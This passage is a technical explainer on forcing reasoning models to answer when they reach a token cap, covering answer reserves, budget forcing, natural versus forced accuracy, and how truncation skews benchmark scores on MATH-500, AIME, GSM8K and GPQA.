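# Forcing a final answer when a reasoning model runs out of tokens: how answer reserves work and what they do to benchmark scores

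## How a token cap turns unfinished reasoning into a wrong answer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. The working raises accuracy on hard problems, but it can run to thousands of words even when the answer is a single number. Anyone testing the model on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers) therefore has to decide how much it may write. If the model reaches that limit while still working, it has given no answer, and the usual scoring rule marks the question wrong. One way to deal with this is an answer reserve, where the tester sets aside part of the limit for the answer, stops the working when the rest is used up, and makes the model answer from what it has.

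The allowance is a number of tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes. A token may be a short word, a piece of a longer one, a few digits or a punctuation mark, and the model produces them one at a time. A reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, then an end-of-thinking marker, a special token or string that closes the trace and opens the answer. The model generates this marker itself, just as it generates the rest of its output, so the length of the trace depends on when the model produces the marker. The trace can add many tokens to the output. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching on reasoning in a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family raised its accuracy by 24.1% but used 4.5 times as many tokens.

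The token cap is the largest number of tokens the model may generate for one question, including both reasoning and answer. It is a setting in the software that runs the test, so two laboratories can test the same model under very different caps. Commercial services have the same setting. OpenAI counts its models' hidden reasoning tokens towards the output limit and bills them as output. In its developer guide, OpenAI warns that a response can be returned marked "incomplete" before any visible text appears, and recommends leaving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and answer when starting out.

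After the model stops, a program called a grader extracts the answer from the output and compares it with the reference. To make the answer easy to find, the prompt asks for it in a set form. In mathematics this is usually the typesetting command `\boxed{}`, which draws a box around the final result. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) counts an output only if the extracted answer is an integer that matches the reference exactly. Other graders have fallbacks. The one in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) looks for a box first, then for a phrase such as "the answer is", then for a code block, and finally applies rules of thumb to the last line.

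### One problem, cut off

One problem in MATH, a large collection of competition problems, is to find four distinct integers whose pairwise sums are 10, 18, 19, 20, 21 and 29. The solution is short. Call the integers a, b, c and d in increasing order. The two smallest sums are a + b = 10 and a + c = 18, and b + c must be 19 or 20. Adding the first two sums and subtracting b + c gives 2a = 28 − (b + c). Since 2a is even, b + c must be 20, so a is 4 and the other integers are 6, 14 and 15.

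*Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of methods for making models improve themselves, describes one model's attempt at this problem under a cap of 2,048 tokens. The model had learned from a teacher model to work through cases in prose, and it was still doing so when it ran out of tokens. Its output stops in the middle of an expression, with no box and no stated answer. The extractor therefore returns nothing, and the grader records a zero, the same score it would give a model that had finished and boxed the wrong four numbers.

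At that stage of the model's training, 65.3% of responses hit the cap and scored zero. Accuracy among the responses that did finish had risen from 0.656 to 0.845, but the scores made the training method look like the most destructive in the study. *Phantom Gains* points out that the truncation rate, the share of responses that stop because they reached the cap, would have exposed the mistake with no extra work.

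A trace can also score zero even though it contains the right answer. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied pruned models, which had many of their weights removed to save computation. Two models with 60% of their weights removed often failed to finish harder MATH problems within 16,384 tokens. About 40% of those unfinished traces contained the correct answer, typically stated around an eighth of the way through. These models were damaged and very prone to looping, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens in unpruned models.

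For intact models the evidence is less direct. *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) cut traces from Qwen3-4B at successive points and prompted the model for a short answer at each one. In 87.8% of the traces, a correct answer appeared early and stayed the same at every later check. The median point at which this happened was 21.1% of the way through. On a pie-chart problem whose answer is 107 degrees, the model would have answered 107 after 1,235 tokens, 106 a little later, and 107 at every check from 1,573 tokens on. In *Concise-9B* (2026), which used a budget of about 32,000 tokens, the answer was fixed before the end in 88% and 83% of traces on two sets of problems. Wrong answers often settled early too. Most of these traces presumably finished, whereas traces that hit a cap tend to come from harder questions, where the answer may settle late or never.

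In *Concise-9B*, the model would also have given its final answer long before it wrote that answer down as a conclusion. Until it writes the conclusion, a grader that only reads the text has no answer to extract. Letting the grader take any number it finds is unreliable, because a trace is full of numbers. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored one frozen set of outputs with three extraction rules and got accuracies from 54.59% to 90.37%. The loosest rule gave the lowest accuracy because it mistook intermediate arithmetic for answers.

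### The benchmarks and their answer formats

Work on answer reserves repeatedly uses five benchmarks. They differ in how long a model needs to reason and in the average score it would get by guessing blindly.

| Benchmark | Questions | Form of the answer | Chance of a blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 school-level word problems (test set) | a number | negligible |
| MATH-500 | 500 competition problems | a number or expression | negligible |
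| AIME | 15 competition problems per paper | an integer from 0 to 999 | 1 in 1,000 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 graduate-level science questions | one of four options | 1 in 4 |
| MMLU-Pro | questions from many subjects | one of ten options | 1 in 10 |

The AIME 2025 benchmark has 30 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so one truncated response can visibly change a model's score.

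The prompts printed in *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) require narrow answer formats. The model must box only the integer on AIME and only the letter, from A to J, on MMLU-Pro. On MATH-500 it must write fractions as fractions and put the final answer in the last box. The last column of the table matters when an evaluator demands answers from unfinished traces. A model that has made no progress on a GPQA question will still be right about a quarter of the time if it must pick an option, whereas a blind guess on AIME is almost never right.

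### Natural and forced accuracy

The treatment of unfinished responses can change a score, and Brown and colleagues name two ways to calculate it. Natural accuracy uses only what the model produced on its own and counts a response as wrong if its reasoning never closed. Forced accuracy leaves finished responses as they are, but the model is prompted to give a final answer for each response that reached the cap, and that answer is graded.

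Brown and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 with a cap of 16,384 tokens and measured a natural accuracy of 93.89% and a forced accuracy of 95.23%. The gap is small because few responses hit so high a cap on this benchmark, but it was enough to reverse a comparison with a second version of the model, which they had trained to stop earlier. The second version had a higher natural accuracy than the original (94.38%) because it finished more often, but its forced accuracy was slightly lower (94.73%).

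### Truncation under large caps

At a budget of roughly 2,000 tokens, Zeng and colleagues recorded scores on AIME 2025 of 10.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.0% for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Kimi's responses averaged 2,048 tokens, which suggests that every one of them hit the limit and that the zero doesn't reflect its mathematical ability. Caps can lower scores on easy questions too. In tests of basic arithmetic by Srivastava and colleagues, a limit of 1,024 tokens reduced reasoning-model accuracy from 72% to 44%.

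Generous caps reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, capped every response at 32,768 tokens and had each model answer each question eight times. The four reasoning models had the following truncation rates, in percent.

| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 9.17 |
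| Qwen3-32B | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 7.92 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.88 | 11.39 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 10.28 |

The cap hardly mattered on MATH-500, where responses averaged between 4,000 and just over 6,000 tokens. On AIME, responses averaged between about 14,500 and 18,000 tokens, and the cap cut off roughly one in ten. An average over all the benchmarks would have hidden this difference, so Althoubi recommends reporting the truncation rate for each one separately.

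These models got between 22% and 29% of their AIME responses wrong, and Althoubi's figures imply that between a quarter and just over a third of those wrong responses contained no extractable answer. A truncated response can still contain one, though. Qwen3-8B hit the cap in 66 of its 720 AIME responses but left only 56 without an answer, so at least ten of the capped responses contained something the grader could extract as an answer.

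The loss can be even larger outside mathematics, because testers often set output budgets with short answers in mind. *Same question, different history* (2026), a study of language, national identity and credit, queried two reasoning models under a fixed output budget. One of them, GLM-5.1, returned a complete answer in only about 23% of cases. Switching off its reasoning raised the rate to about 95%. That fix was sensible for the study's purpose, but a tester who wants to measure how well a model reasons can't use it.

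### Raising the cap, and why that is not always possible

The obvious remedy is a larger cap. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on 512 GSM8K questions with caps of 256 and 1,024 tokens. The larger cap improved the result on 197 questions and left it unchanged on the other 315. It helped because far fewer responses were cut off. On the full test set, 59.2% of responses hit the cap at 256 tokens and accuracy was 51.55%, while at 1,024 tokens 0.2% hit it and accuracy was 93.18%. Raising the cap further to 4,096 tokens changed seven of the 1,319 answers and improved none.

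The responses in this experiment averaged only about 290 tokens when they had room to finish, so the model's thinking mode was evidently off and the cap cut short an ordinary worked solution. With thinking on, a 256-token cap always fell inside the reasoning trace. The model produced no answer tokens and scored 8.4%, presumably because the extractor picked up numbers from the trace. *CleanScore* (2026) reports a second case, in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.710 to 0.930 on GSM8K when a larger budget eliminated truncation. The answer parser changed in the same step, so not all of the gain can be attributed to the larger budget.

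A larger cap lets the model finish its reasoning and give its own answer. To force an answer, the evaluator stops the reasoning early and asks for a result, which then depends on how far the model had got. Raising the cap is the cleaner remedy where it is available and works, but it has limits.

Cost is one reason for a cap, although most responses stop well short of it. Doubling the cap for Qwen3-8B on AIME could add at most about 3,000 tokens per question to an average of 16,000, because only the 9% of responses that hit the old cap could use the extra room. Those few become very long, however, and someone pays for them even if they never reach an answer. At the list price that Zeng and colleagues give for GPT-5.5, $30 per million output tokens, a single response of 32,768 tokens costs about a dollar.

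The context window is a harder limit than the output cap because no setting in the test software can enlarge it. The window is the total amount of text, including prompt and output, that a model can handle at once. Reasoning tokens take up space in it even when the user can't see them. OpenAI's models stop with an incomplete response when they fill the window, just as they do at the output cap.

Some traces would not finish under any cap. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a model attempting an AIME 2025 geometry problem whose answer is 293. The model kept reconsidering the same constraints, with 34 phrases of self-revision in 30,922 characters, until it ran out of tokens. A model with different training solved the problem in 6,640 characters. Nguyen and colleagues raised the cap for their pruned models from 16,384 to 65,536 tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter model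 with half its weights removed, the share of AIME responses that never finished fell from 42.5% to 12.5%, but accuracy barely changed. Across all their settings, the larger cap recovered between zero and three additional correct traces. Models with more of their weights removed mostly kept looping until they reached the new limit.

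## Ending the reasoning and asking for the answer

An evaluator who can't raise the cap, or finds that raising it doesn't help, can still get an answer from an unfinished trace. The procedure splits the total cap *c* into a reasoning limit *t* and an answer reserve *s*, so c = t + s. The test software handles each question as follows.

1. Give the model the question and count the tokens in its reasoning trace.
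2. If the model closes the trace before the count reaches *t*, leave it alone and let it write its answer.
3. If the count reaches *t* while the trace is still open, stop the model and append the end-of-thinking marker, along with any closing text.
4. Let the model continue from there for at most *s* tokens, then grade the answer.

This works because a language model chooses each token based on all the text before it. Software can stop the model after any token, add some words and start it again. The model continues as if it had generated those words itself, because nothing in its input marks them as inserted.

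Step 3 can take one or two calls to the model. *REChart* (2026), a study of models that edit charts, uses two. The first call is limited to *t* tokens, and if the model uses them all, the software appends the closing text and makes a second call for the answer. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes a one-call version. Before each new token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. When the token count reaches the limit, the software sets every score except the closing marker's to minus infinity, so the model can only generate that marker next. The counter must start when generation begins, because the opening marker is already in the prompt template and a counter that waited for the model to generate it would never start.

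The software has to enforce the token limit because simply telling a model its limit doesn't reliably work. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, told Qwen3.5-4B at the start of its trace that it had 4,000 tokens for reasoning. Its average response on AIME problems fell only from 27,300 tokens to 23,400.

### One run in tokens

Zavidnyi and colleagues also print a forced run of the same model on a problem from AIME 2024. The model must find the largest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever any one of its digits is changed to 1, divide it by 1,000, and add the quotient to the remainder. The number is 5,694, so the answer is 5 + 694 = 699.

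The reasoning limit was 4,096 tokens and the reserve 120, for a total cap of 4,216. The model was still rechecking its equations when it reached the reasoning limit. The software then stopped the reasoning and inserted the end-of-thinking marker, the words "Final Answer:" and the start of a box. The model hadn't reasoned far enough to get the right answer, and it put 10 in the box. The grader looked for an answer in the last five lines, found 10 and marked it wrong. An ordinary run with the same total cap would also have scored zero unless the model had finished in the last 120 tokens.

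If the model had ended its reasoning after 3,000 tokens and written a 300-token solution, the software would have left the 3,300-token response unchanged. This exemption matters when the reserve is small. If the 120-token limit also applied to answers the model began by itself, it would cut off that solution.

The trigger in this experiment also differs slightly from step 3. The software intervenes when a response reaches the limit without an answer the grader can read, even if the model has already closed its trace. A model that is halfway through a long written solution at token 4,096 therefore gets the closing text too.

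### From budget forcing to a fixed split

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) made the idea widely known in January 2025 with *s1*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked examples and used a technique they called budget forcing to shorten or lengthen its reasoning.

To shorten the reasoning, the software appends the end-of-thinking marker once the trace reaches a maximum length, optionally followed by "Final Answer:". This method resembles an answer reserve. To lengthen the reasoning, the software blocks the marker when the model is about to end its trace and adds the word "Wait", which usually leads the model to check its work. In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", then counts again after "Wait" and finds three.

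The best-known result in *s1* is a rise from 50.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2024, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. The rise came from lengthening the model's reasoning by blocking it from stopping, which the software did two, four or six times in the highest-scoring runs. In these runs, the model had already reached the end of its reasoning and would have answered without intervention. The rise is therefore not evidence for an answer reserve, which is meant to rescue responses that haven't ended.

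The gain from "Wait" also looks smaller in later tests. In *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) tried it on three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They drew 64 responses to each AIME 2024 problem and added "Wait" up to three times per response. Accuracy rose by 0.1, 1.1 and 2.7 percentage points, and each score had a standard error of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points.

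The rule in *s1* limits the reasoning but doesn't specify how many tokens the answer should get. *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, May 2025) divides the total budget into *t* tokens for thinking and *s* for the solution, as in the algorithm above. The software closes an unfinished trace with the marker alone, and the limit of *s* tokens also applies when the model starts the solution by itself. In the coding experiments, *s* was fixed at about 1,000 and *t* ranged from about 1,000 to 4,000.

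Xu and colleagues found that accuracy was lowest when the output was cut off, higher with the *s1* method, and highest with separate budgets. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reserving tokens, because the closing text also differed. The *s1* method prompts for a final answer, while the separate-budget method only closes the trace.

Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) appeared in the same month and describes a stop instruction for the Qwen3 models. When the reasoning reaches a length the user has chosen, the software halts it and inserts a sentence that begins "Considering the limited time by the user, I have to give the solution", followed by the end-of-thinking marker. Alibaba had trained these models to answer both with and without thinking, and the report describes the ability to answer from incomplete thinking as a by-product of that training. Researchers have since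 trained models specifically for forced stops.

Sun, Wang and colleagues applied a similar method to 30 models in *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint*, a November 2025 paper at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They stopped the output 25 tokens before the budget ran out and appended "Time's Up! Therefore, the final answer is:". The prompt included instructions for what to do if the words "Time's Up!" appeared. Only six of the models were reasoning models, so most had no separate reasoning trace to close.

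Their early-stopping method scored higher than a plain cutoff at tight budgets on both of their mathematics benchmarks. However, only the early-stopping runs had the warning in the prompt, so the two conditions differed from the start. On MATH-500, the accuracies still differed by up to 5% after levelling off at larger budgets, where few responses should need stopping. The warning may account for some of that difference.

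### What the closing text contains

With a bare marker, the model's input is the question, the trace up to the limit (which may fall mid-word) and the marker. The input has no instruction to keep the answer short, so the model may write out a full solution, and every token of it comes out of the reserve. Leaving the length open can help when the task needs a long answer. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) uses a bare marker with models that have to write programs, and gives the answer the rest of a 32,000-token budget.

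An answer prefix also supplies the first words of the answer, so the model only has to complete it. The prefix can match the benchmark's format, and the reserve can be smaller. Zavidnyi and colleagues allow 120 tokens for an AIME answer. For GPQA Diamond, they allow 16 and stop at the first line break because the answer is a single letter. For LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, they allow 1,024 because the grader needs a complete program. They count only the tokens the model generates, so the marker and prefix don't use up any of the reserve.

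A prefix can also test whether a model is ready to stop, so that reasoning ends based on the model's confidence instead of a token count. In *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) let the model reason until it writes a word such as "Wait", which often marks a change of approach, and replace that word with a prompt for a boxed answer. If the model gives the tokens of this trial answer a high enough average probability, the software ends the reasoning. Otherwise, it discards the trial answer and lets the model continue.

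The third kind of closing text is a notice that time or tokens have run out. Some notices read as if the model had written them, including the Qwen3 sentence and the one in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), which begins "I have run out of thinking budget". Others read like an interruption from outside, such as "Time is up." in *REChart*. The *REChart* notice comes just before the marker, so it is part of the reasoning trace, unlike an answer prefix, which comes after the marker and is part of the answer.

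A notice that time is limited gives the model a reason to be brief, but it also adds information to the question. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), which tests how reasoning models interpret "some" and "or", controls for this by stopping the thinking at limits from 64 to 2,048 tokens, once with Qwen3's own sentence and once with only the closing marker. If the two versions gave different answers, the mention of limited time could be the cause.

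Even small changes to the prompt can affect a score. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tests models on questions about images and video, and one of its settings gives them a thinking prompt with an empty trace. For some models, this prompt differs from the ordinary no-thinking prompt only by a line that sets the reasoning effort or a flag that turns thinking on. These models were 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate with the thinking prompt, although they did no reasoning with either prompt. An evaluator who compares forced answers with no-thinking answers may therefore measure the effect of the template as well as the effect of the reasoning.

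### Separate passes, other readers and option scores

The evaluator can also put the unfinished trace in a new request. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the truncated trace to the same model in non-thinking mode, where it answers directly, and set a separate token budget for this second pass. The model uses the trace as input instead of continuing it.

The second pass also has to process the whole trace again as input, which a count of generated tokens leaves out. In one version of the method on MATH-500, the average per question was 2,645 generated tokens, or 3,931 tokens with the reprocessed trace included. Forcing the answer in the original context avoids most of this work, because the software can reuse the intermediate results from processing the trace the first time.

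*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used two protocols for seven reasoning models, depending on what the hosting service supported. Five models received a new request with thinking switched off. The request contained the original question and the partial trace, described as the model's own reasoning, and asked for an option letter and a confidence rating in at most 48 tokens. For the other two, the software rebuilt the original response, closed the trace and added "Answer:". The model then had four tokens to produce a letter.

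The new request can also go to a different model. Wang and colleagues gave the question, its options and roughly the last 1,000 tokens of reasoning to Jev, a model that chooses from a list of options without writing any text. With reasoning limited to 1,500 tokens, Jev averaged 75.8% across the seven reasoning models and five multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 71.7% when the reasoning models answered for themselves. Jev was also slightly cheaper. It cost 34.5% as much as letting the reasoning finish, compared with 38.3% for the forced answers.

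Jev scored 68.0% on the same questions without a trace, so much of its accuracy came from its own ability to answer them. Its higher score therefore isn't a better measure of the reasoning models. The shorter excerpt doesn't seem to explain Jev's lead either. On questions where the limit had interrupted their reasoning, the reasoning models scored 56.4% with the whole trace and 57.0% with only the last 1,000 tokens.

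For multiple-choice questions, the software can compare the probabilities the model gives to the option letters instead of having it write an answer. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) does this with small reasoning models that choose bids in an auction. After a fixed number of reasoning tokens, the software adds a prompt for the answer and picks the most probable next letter. The model generates no answer tokens, so the whole budget can go to reasoning, and there is always a valid answer to grade. The paper treats these forced choices as a measurement device and uses runs in which the model stops by itself to judge how it would perform in practice.

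Choosing an option and writing an answer can give similar results. Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as a reader through two interfaces, one that returns a choice from a list and one that returns a short written answer. At the 1,500-token limit, it averaged 72.9% with the first and 72.5% with the second. They don't assume that both interfaces run the same system, so the comparison isn't a perfect test of the answer format alone.

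A single trace can supply forced answers at many limits. *ThinkJev* (2026) samples one trace and pauses it at several points, including 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens. At each point, the software copies the model's state, appends a sentence that ends the reasoning and reads the answer from the copy, while the original trace continues. With the same random seed, a run limited to 512 tokens would have produced the same first 512 tokens, so the copy gives the answer that run would have given. If the prompt states the limit, however, the traces may differ from the start, and each limit needs its own run.

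### Reserves inside the cap and on top of it

Some evaluators count the answer reserve as part of the stated token budget, which leaves the model fewer tokens for reasoning. Others let the model use the whole budget for reasoning and then add tokens for the answer, so the total exceeds the stated budget.

With a nominal cap of 4,096 tokens and a reserve of 1,024, a reserve inside the cap stops the reasoning at 3,072 tokens and keeps the total at 4,096. A reserve on top of the cap lets the reasoning run to 4,096, and the total rises 25% to 5,120. A model that would stop reasoning after 3,500 tokens and then give a short answer finishes normally with the reserve on top, but has to answer 428 tokens early with the reserve inside. Compared with an ordinary run at 4,096, a reserve on top can only add correct answers, because every response that finished in the ordinary run stays the same. A reserve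 inside the cap can also lose correct answers, because it cuts short some responses that would have finished.

The label on a result may not show whether the answer reserve was counted inside the token cap or added to it. Ringel and colleagues tested reasoning budgets of 8,192 and 9,216 tokens and added 1,024 for the answer each time, so their 8,192-token setting allowed 9,216 tokens in total. Another evaluator could run that same setting, call it a 9,216-token cap with a reserve inside, and appear to be using the larger of the two budgets.

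*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) has a more extreme case, in which ordinary runs had 512 tokens for thinking and answering combined, while forced runs had 512 for thinking and another 1,500 for the answer (2,012 in total). The forced runs hit their limits much less often in most of the comparisons, but they also had nearly four times as many tokens. The paper therefore attributes the improvement to forcing and the larger budget together.

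The table gives the settings in tokens for several of these experiments. *B* is a budget that the evaluator varies.

| Experiment | Reasoning limit | Answer allowance | Total | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | *B* − 25 | 25 | *B* | inside |
| *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* | 0 to 28,000 | whatever remains | 32,000 | inside |
| Xu and colleagues, code | about 1,000 to 4,000 | about 1,000 | about 2,000 to 5,000 | inside, with both parts stated |
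| Zavidnyi and colleagues, AIME | 4,096 | 120 | 4,216 | on top |
| Ringel and colleagues | 8,192 or 9,216 | 1,024 | 9,216 or 10,240 | on top |
| *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* | 512 | 1,500 | 2,012 | on top |

Whether the answer reserve is added to the token cap or included in it matters much less when an evaluator reports both the reasoning limit and the reserve. A run with 4,096 reasoning tokens plus a 120-token reserve is the same as a run with a 4,216-token cap that includes the reserve. The fair comparison for either is an ordinary run with a cap of 4,216 tokens.

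Zavidnyi and colleagues made that comparison without running the model again. They took saved responses from a long ordinary run and gave credit only to correct ones that had finished within the forced run's token total. They left the entry for their largest AIME setting blank because the forced run's total was 65,656 tokens, while the saved run had stopped at 65,536 with some responses unfinished.

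## What a reserve gains, what it costs and how large it should be

An answer reserve changes the result only on questions where the model is still reasoning when it reaches its limit. Its effect on the score therefore depends on how many such questions there are and how much better or worse the model scores on them with a forced answer than without one.

### Finished and truncated responses

Nie and colleagues start from a simple identity. Let F(c) be the share of responses that finish within a cap of c tokens. Then:

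accuracy at cap c = F(c) × accuracy of finished responses + (1 − F(c)) × accuracy of truncated responses

This is a weighted average, so it holds for any model and benchmark if all the terms come from the same run. It is useful because it separates wrong answers from missing ones.

With thinking on and a cap of 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B finished 37.4% of its responses on GSM8K, and 99.0% of those were right. Of the 62.6% it didn't finish, 31.8% were right. Weighting each accuracy by its share of responses gives 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%, which matches the recorded score. With a cap of 256 tokens, the model finished only 1.4% of its responses and scored 18.0%. Finished responses account for 35.6 of the 38.9 points between the two scores, since their contribution rose from 1.4 points to 37.0.

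Truncated responses scored 31.8% even though most contained no stated answer, partly because the grader fell back on the last number in the text, which in a short word problem is sometimes the answer. The truncated group also included some finished responses, because Nie and colleagues counted a response as finished only if it used less than 95% of the cap. Counting every response that stopped before the cap raises the finished share from 37.4% to 41.3%, so about 4% of all responses had finished but were counted as truncated. If 99% of those were right too, the responses that hit the cap scored about 27%, and natural accuracy, which gives those responses no credit, would be about 41%.

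### The gain from forcing

With a reserve on top of the cap, finished responses stay as they are and only the truncated ones change:

gain = truncation rate × (forced accuracy on truncated items − their accuracy without forcing)

In the GSM8K run, each ten-point increase in accuracy on the truncated responses would add 6.3 points to the overall score. Nie and colleagues treat this gain as never negative, but that is true only if forced answers are at least as accurate as the grader's fallback. A strict grader gives unfinished responses zero, so forcing an answer can't lower the score.

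The gain is large only when both factors are large. *ThinkBit* (2026) tests Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500 at full precision and in compressed versions, with forced answers at several thinking budgets and without forcing at 32,000 tokens. The full-precision model scored 90.2% without forcing and 90.0% when forced at 16,000 tokens. A 0.78 GB version often failed to finish, so forcing an answer after only 1,000 tokens raised its score from 27.8% to 41.4%. Forcing raised the score of a 0.61 GB version from 2.8% to at most 4.6%, because that version could solve very few of the problems at any budget.

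Truncation can also affect strong models more than weak ones. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) ran ten model configurations on 2,787 MATH questions, ten times each, with a cap of 4,096 tokens. The weaker configurations, from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, wrote shorter responses and mostly failed by giving wrong answers. The stronger Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Gemma4-26B configurations more often failed by running out of tokens, so a reserve has more answers to recover from them. The most accurate configuration, Gemma4-31B, was an exception because its responses were short and rarely reached the cap.

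### The loss from a reserve inside the cap

A reserve inside the cap stops the reasoning at t = c − s, which cuts short some responses that would have finished. Let u be the share of responses that are still reasoning at t and would not finish by c, and let d be the share that are still reasoning at t but would finish by c. Then:

net effect = u × (forced accuracy − unforced accuracy) − d × (natural accuracy − forced accuracy)

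The first term uses accuracies for the u group, and the second uses accuracies for the d group. Responses that have closed their traces by t don't appear, because the software doesn't intervene in them. Nie and colleagues derive an equivalent expression from the finishing rates at the two limits. Their MATH-500 runs had an answer budget of 256 tokens after thousands of reasoning tokens, and they treat the loss as small because few traces ended in that window.

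The size of *d* depends on how long the reserve is compared with the model's natural answer. If the model normally takes *a* tokens to answer after closing its trace, it must close the trace by token *c* − *a* to finish within the cap. A reserve of *s* tokens stops the reasoning at *c* − *s*. If *s* is no larger than *a*, every trace that would have led to a finished response has already closed by then, so *d* is zero. If *s* is larger than *a*, the reserve interrupts traces that would have closed between *c* − *s* and *c* − *a*. Natural answers vary in length, so in practice a reserve of about the typical length makes *d* close to zero but not exactly zero.

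In this invented example, a model is given 1,000 questions under a cap of 4,096 tokens, and its natural answers take 300 tokens. In an ordinary run, 700 responses finish and 630 of those are correct. The other 300 score zero. The table shows what three reserves inside the cap would do.

| Reserve | Reasoning limit | Right answers gained from the 300 unfinished responses | Finished responses now interrupted | Right answers lost among those | Score |
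|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 63.0% |
| 300 | 3,796 | 81 | 0 | 0 | 71.1% |
| 1,024 | 3,072 | 75 | 60 | 18 (from 48 to 30) | 68.7% |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 60 | 200 | 80 (from 170 to 90) | 61.0% |

For the 1,024-token reserve, the formula gives 0.30 × (25% − 0%) − 0.06 × (80% − 50%) = 7.5 − 1.8 = 5.7 points. The 2,048-token reserve produces a lower score than no reserve. It interrupts many responses that would have finished, and it forces answers from shorter traces in the 300 that would not have finished, so fewer of those answers are correct.

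A GSM8K test by Nie and colleagues has the same structure. Qwen3-8B scored 56.0% with an ordinary cap of 512 tokens. When they stopped its reasoning at 256 tokens and allowed up to 256 more for an answer in non-thinking mode, it scored 67.6%. The loss term was substantial, because about 36% of responses would have finished between 256 and 512 tokens, nearly all of them correctly. The reserve was also much larger than necessary. Output averaged 263 tokens, about 255 of them reasoning, so a typical answer took around eight. A reserve of 32 tokens would have let most of those 36% finish.

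In the same test, a run set to reserve the last 256 of 512 tokens without switching modes scored 56.0%, the same as the ordinary run. Nie and colleagues conclude that short reasoning is the problem, not the missing answer. However, the two runs also matched in average length (460 tokens) and in how often they hit their budget (62.6%). If reasoning had stopped at 256 tokens, nearly every response would have reached that limit. The software may not have applied the reserve, so the result is weak evidence against reserves.

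### Truncated questions are harder than average

Responses tend to finish early when the question is easy for the model, so a cap tends to truncate responses to harder questions. In MATH-500 runs with a cap of 2,048 tokens, Nie and colleagues recorded an accuracy of 81.4% on the easiest of five difficulty levels and 21.6% on the hardest. Assuming that truncated responses would have been as accurate as finished ones would therefore probably overestimate the gain from a reserve. For the GSM8K run at 512 tokens, that assumption would mean 99% accuracy on the 62.6% of responses that were truncated.

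The accuracy of finished responses also changes with the cap. In the same runs, accuracy was 100% under a cap of 1,024 tokens, but only one of the 500 responses had finished. Under a cap of 2,048 tokens, 89 finished and 78.7% of them were right. The model was the same, but the finished responses now included answers to harder questions.

Jiang and colleagues describe this shift using survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times. At each token count, they estimate the rates at which responses still running finish correctly and incorrectly. In all ten configurations, the rate of correct finishes rose early and then fell, and in several, the rate of incorrect finishes eventually overtook it. A response that has already run for a long time is therefore less likely to end correctly than one that finishes early. Responses continue to finish correctly after the peak,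 so the peak isn't the best place to stop.

The same model can finish a question on one attempt and not on another, so difficulty only partly explains why attempts go unfinished. Jiang and colleagues show three attempts by Qwen3-8B at finding the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. One attempt reached 97 after 1,478 tokens. Another made an arithmetic slip, rejected 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. The third was still testing 43 when it reached the token cap. Forcing an answer at that point might have produced a guess, even though the model can solve the problem on a luckier attempt.

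The evaluator therefore has to measure forced accuracy on the truncated responses themselves. In the seven-model study by Wang and colleagues, a 1,500-token limit interrupted 6,500 of about 15,400 runs. Forced accuracy on those runs was about 15 points lower than the overall score, which includes them. Forced accuracy at one limit also isn't a safe estimate of forced accuracy at another. When Nie and colleagues used their MATH-500 accuracies at 1,024 tokens to predict the score at 2,048, the prediction was about 12 points too low, mainly because accuracy on truncated responses had risen from 17.8% to 36.5%.

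### Guessing and the no-reasoning baseline

Some forced answers are right by luck. A blind guess among k options is right 1/k of the time, so guessing alone adds the truncation rate divided by k to a strict score. With 20% truncation, that is 5 points on a benchmark with four options, 2 points on one with ten, and 0.02 points on AIME. On GPQA Diamond, 20% truncation would leave about 40 questions to guess, with ten right on average. The number right would vary between runs, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 questions, or 1.4 points.

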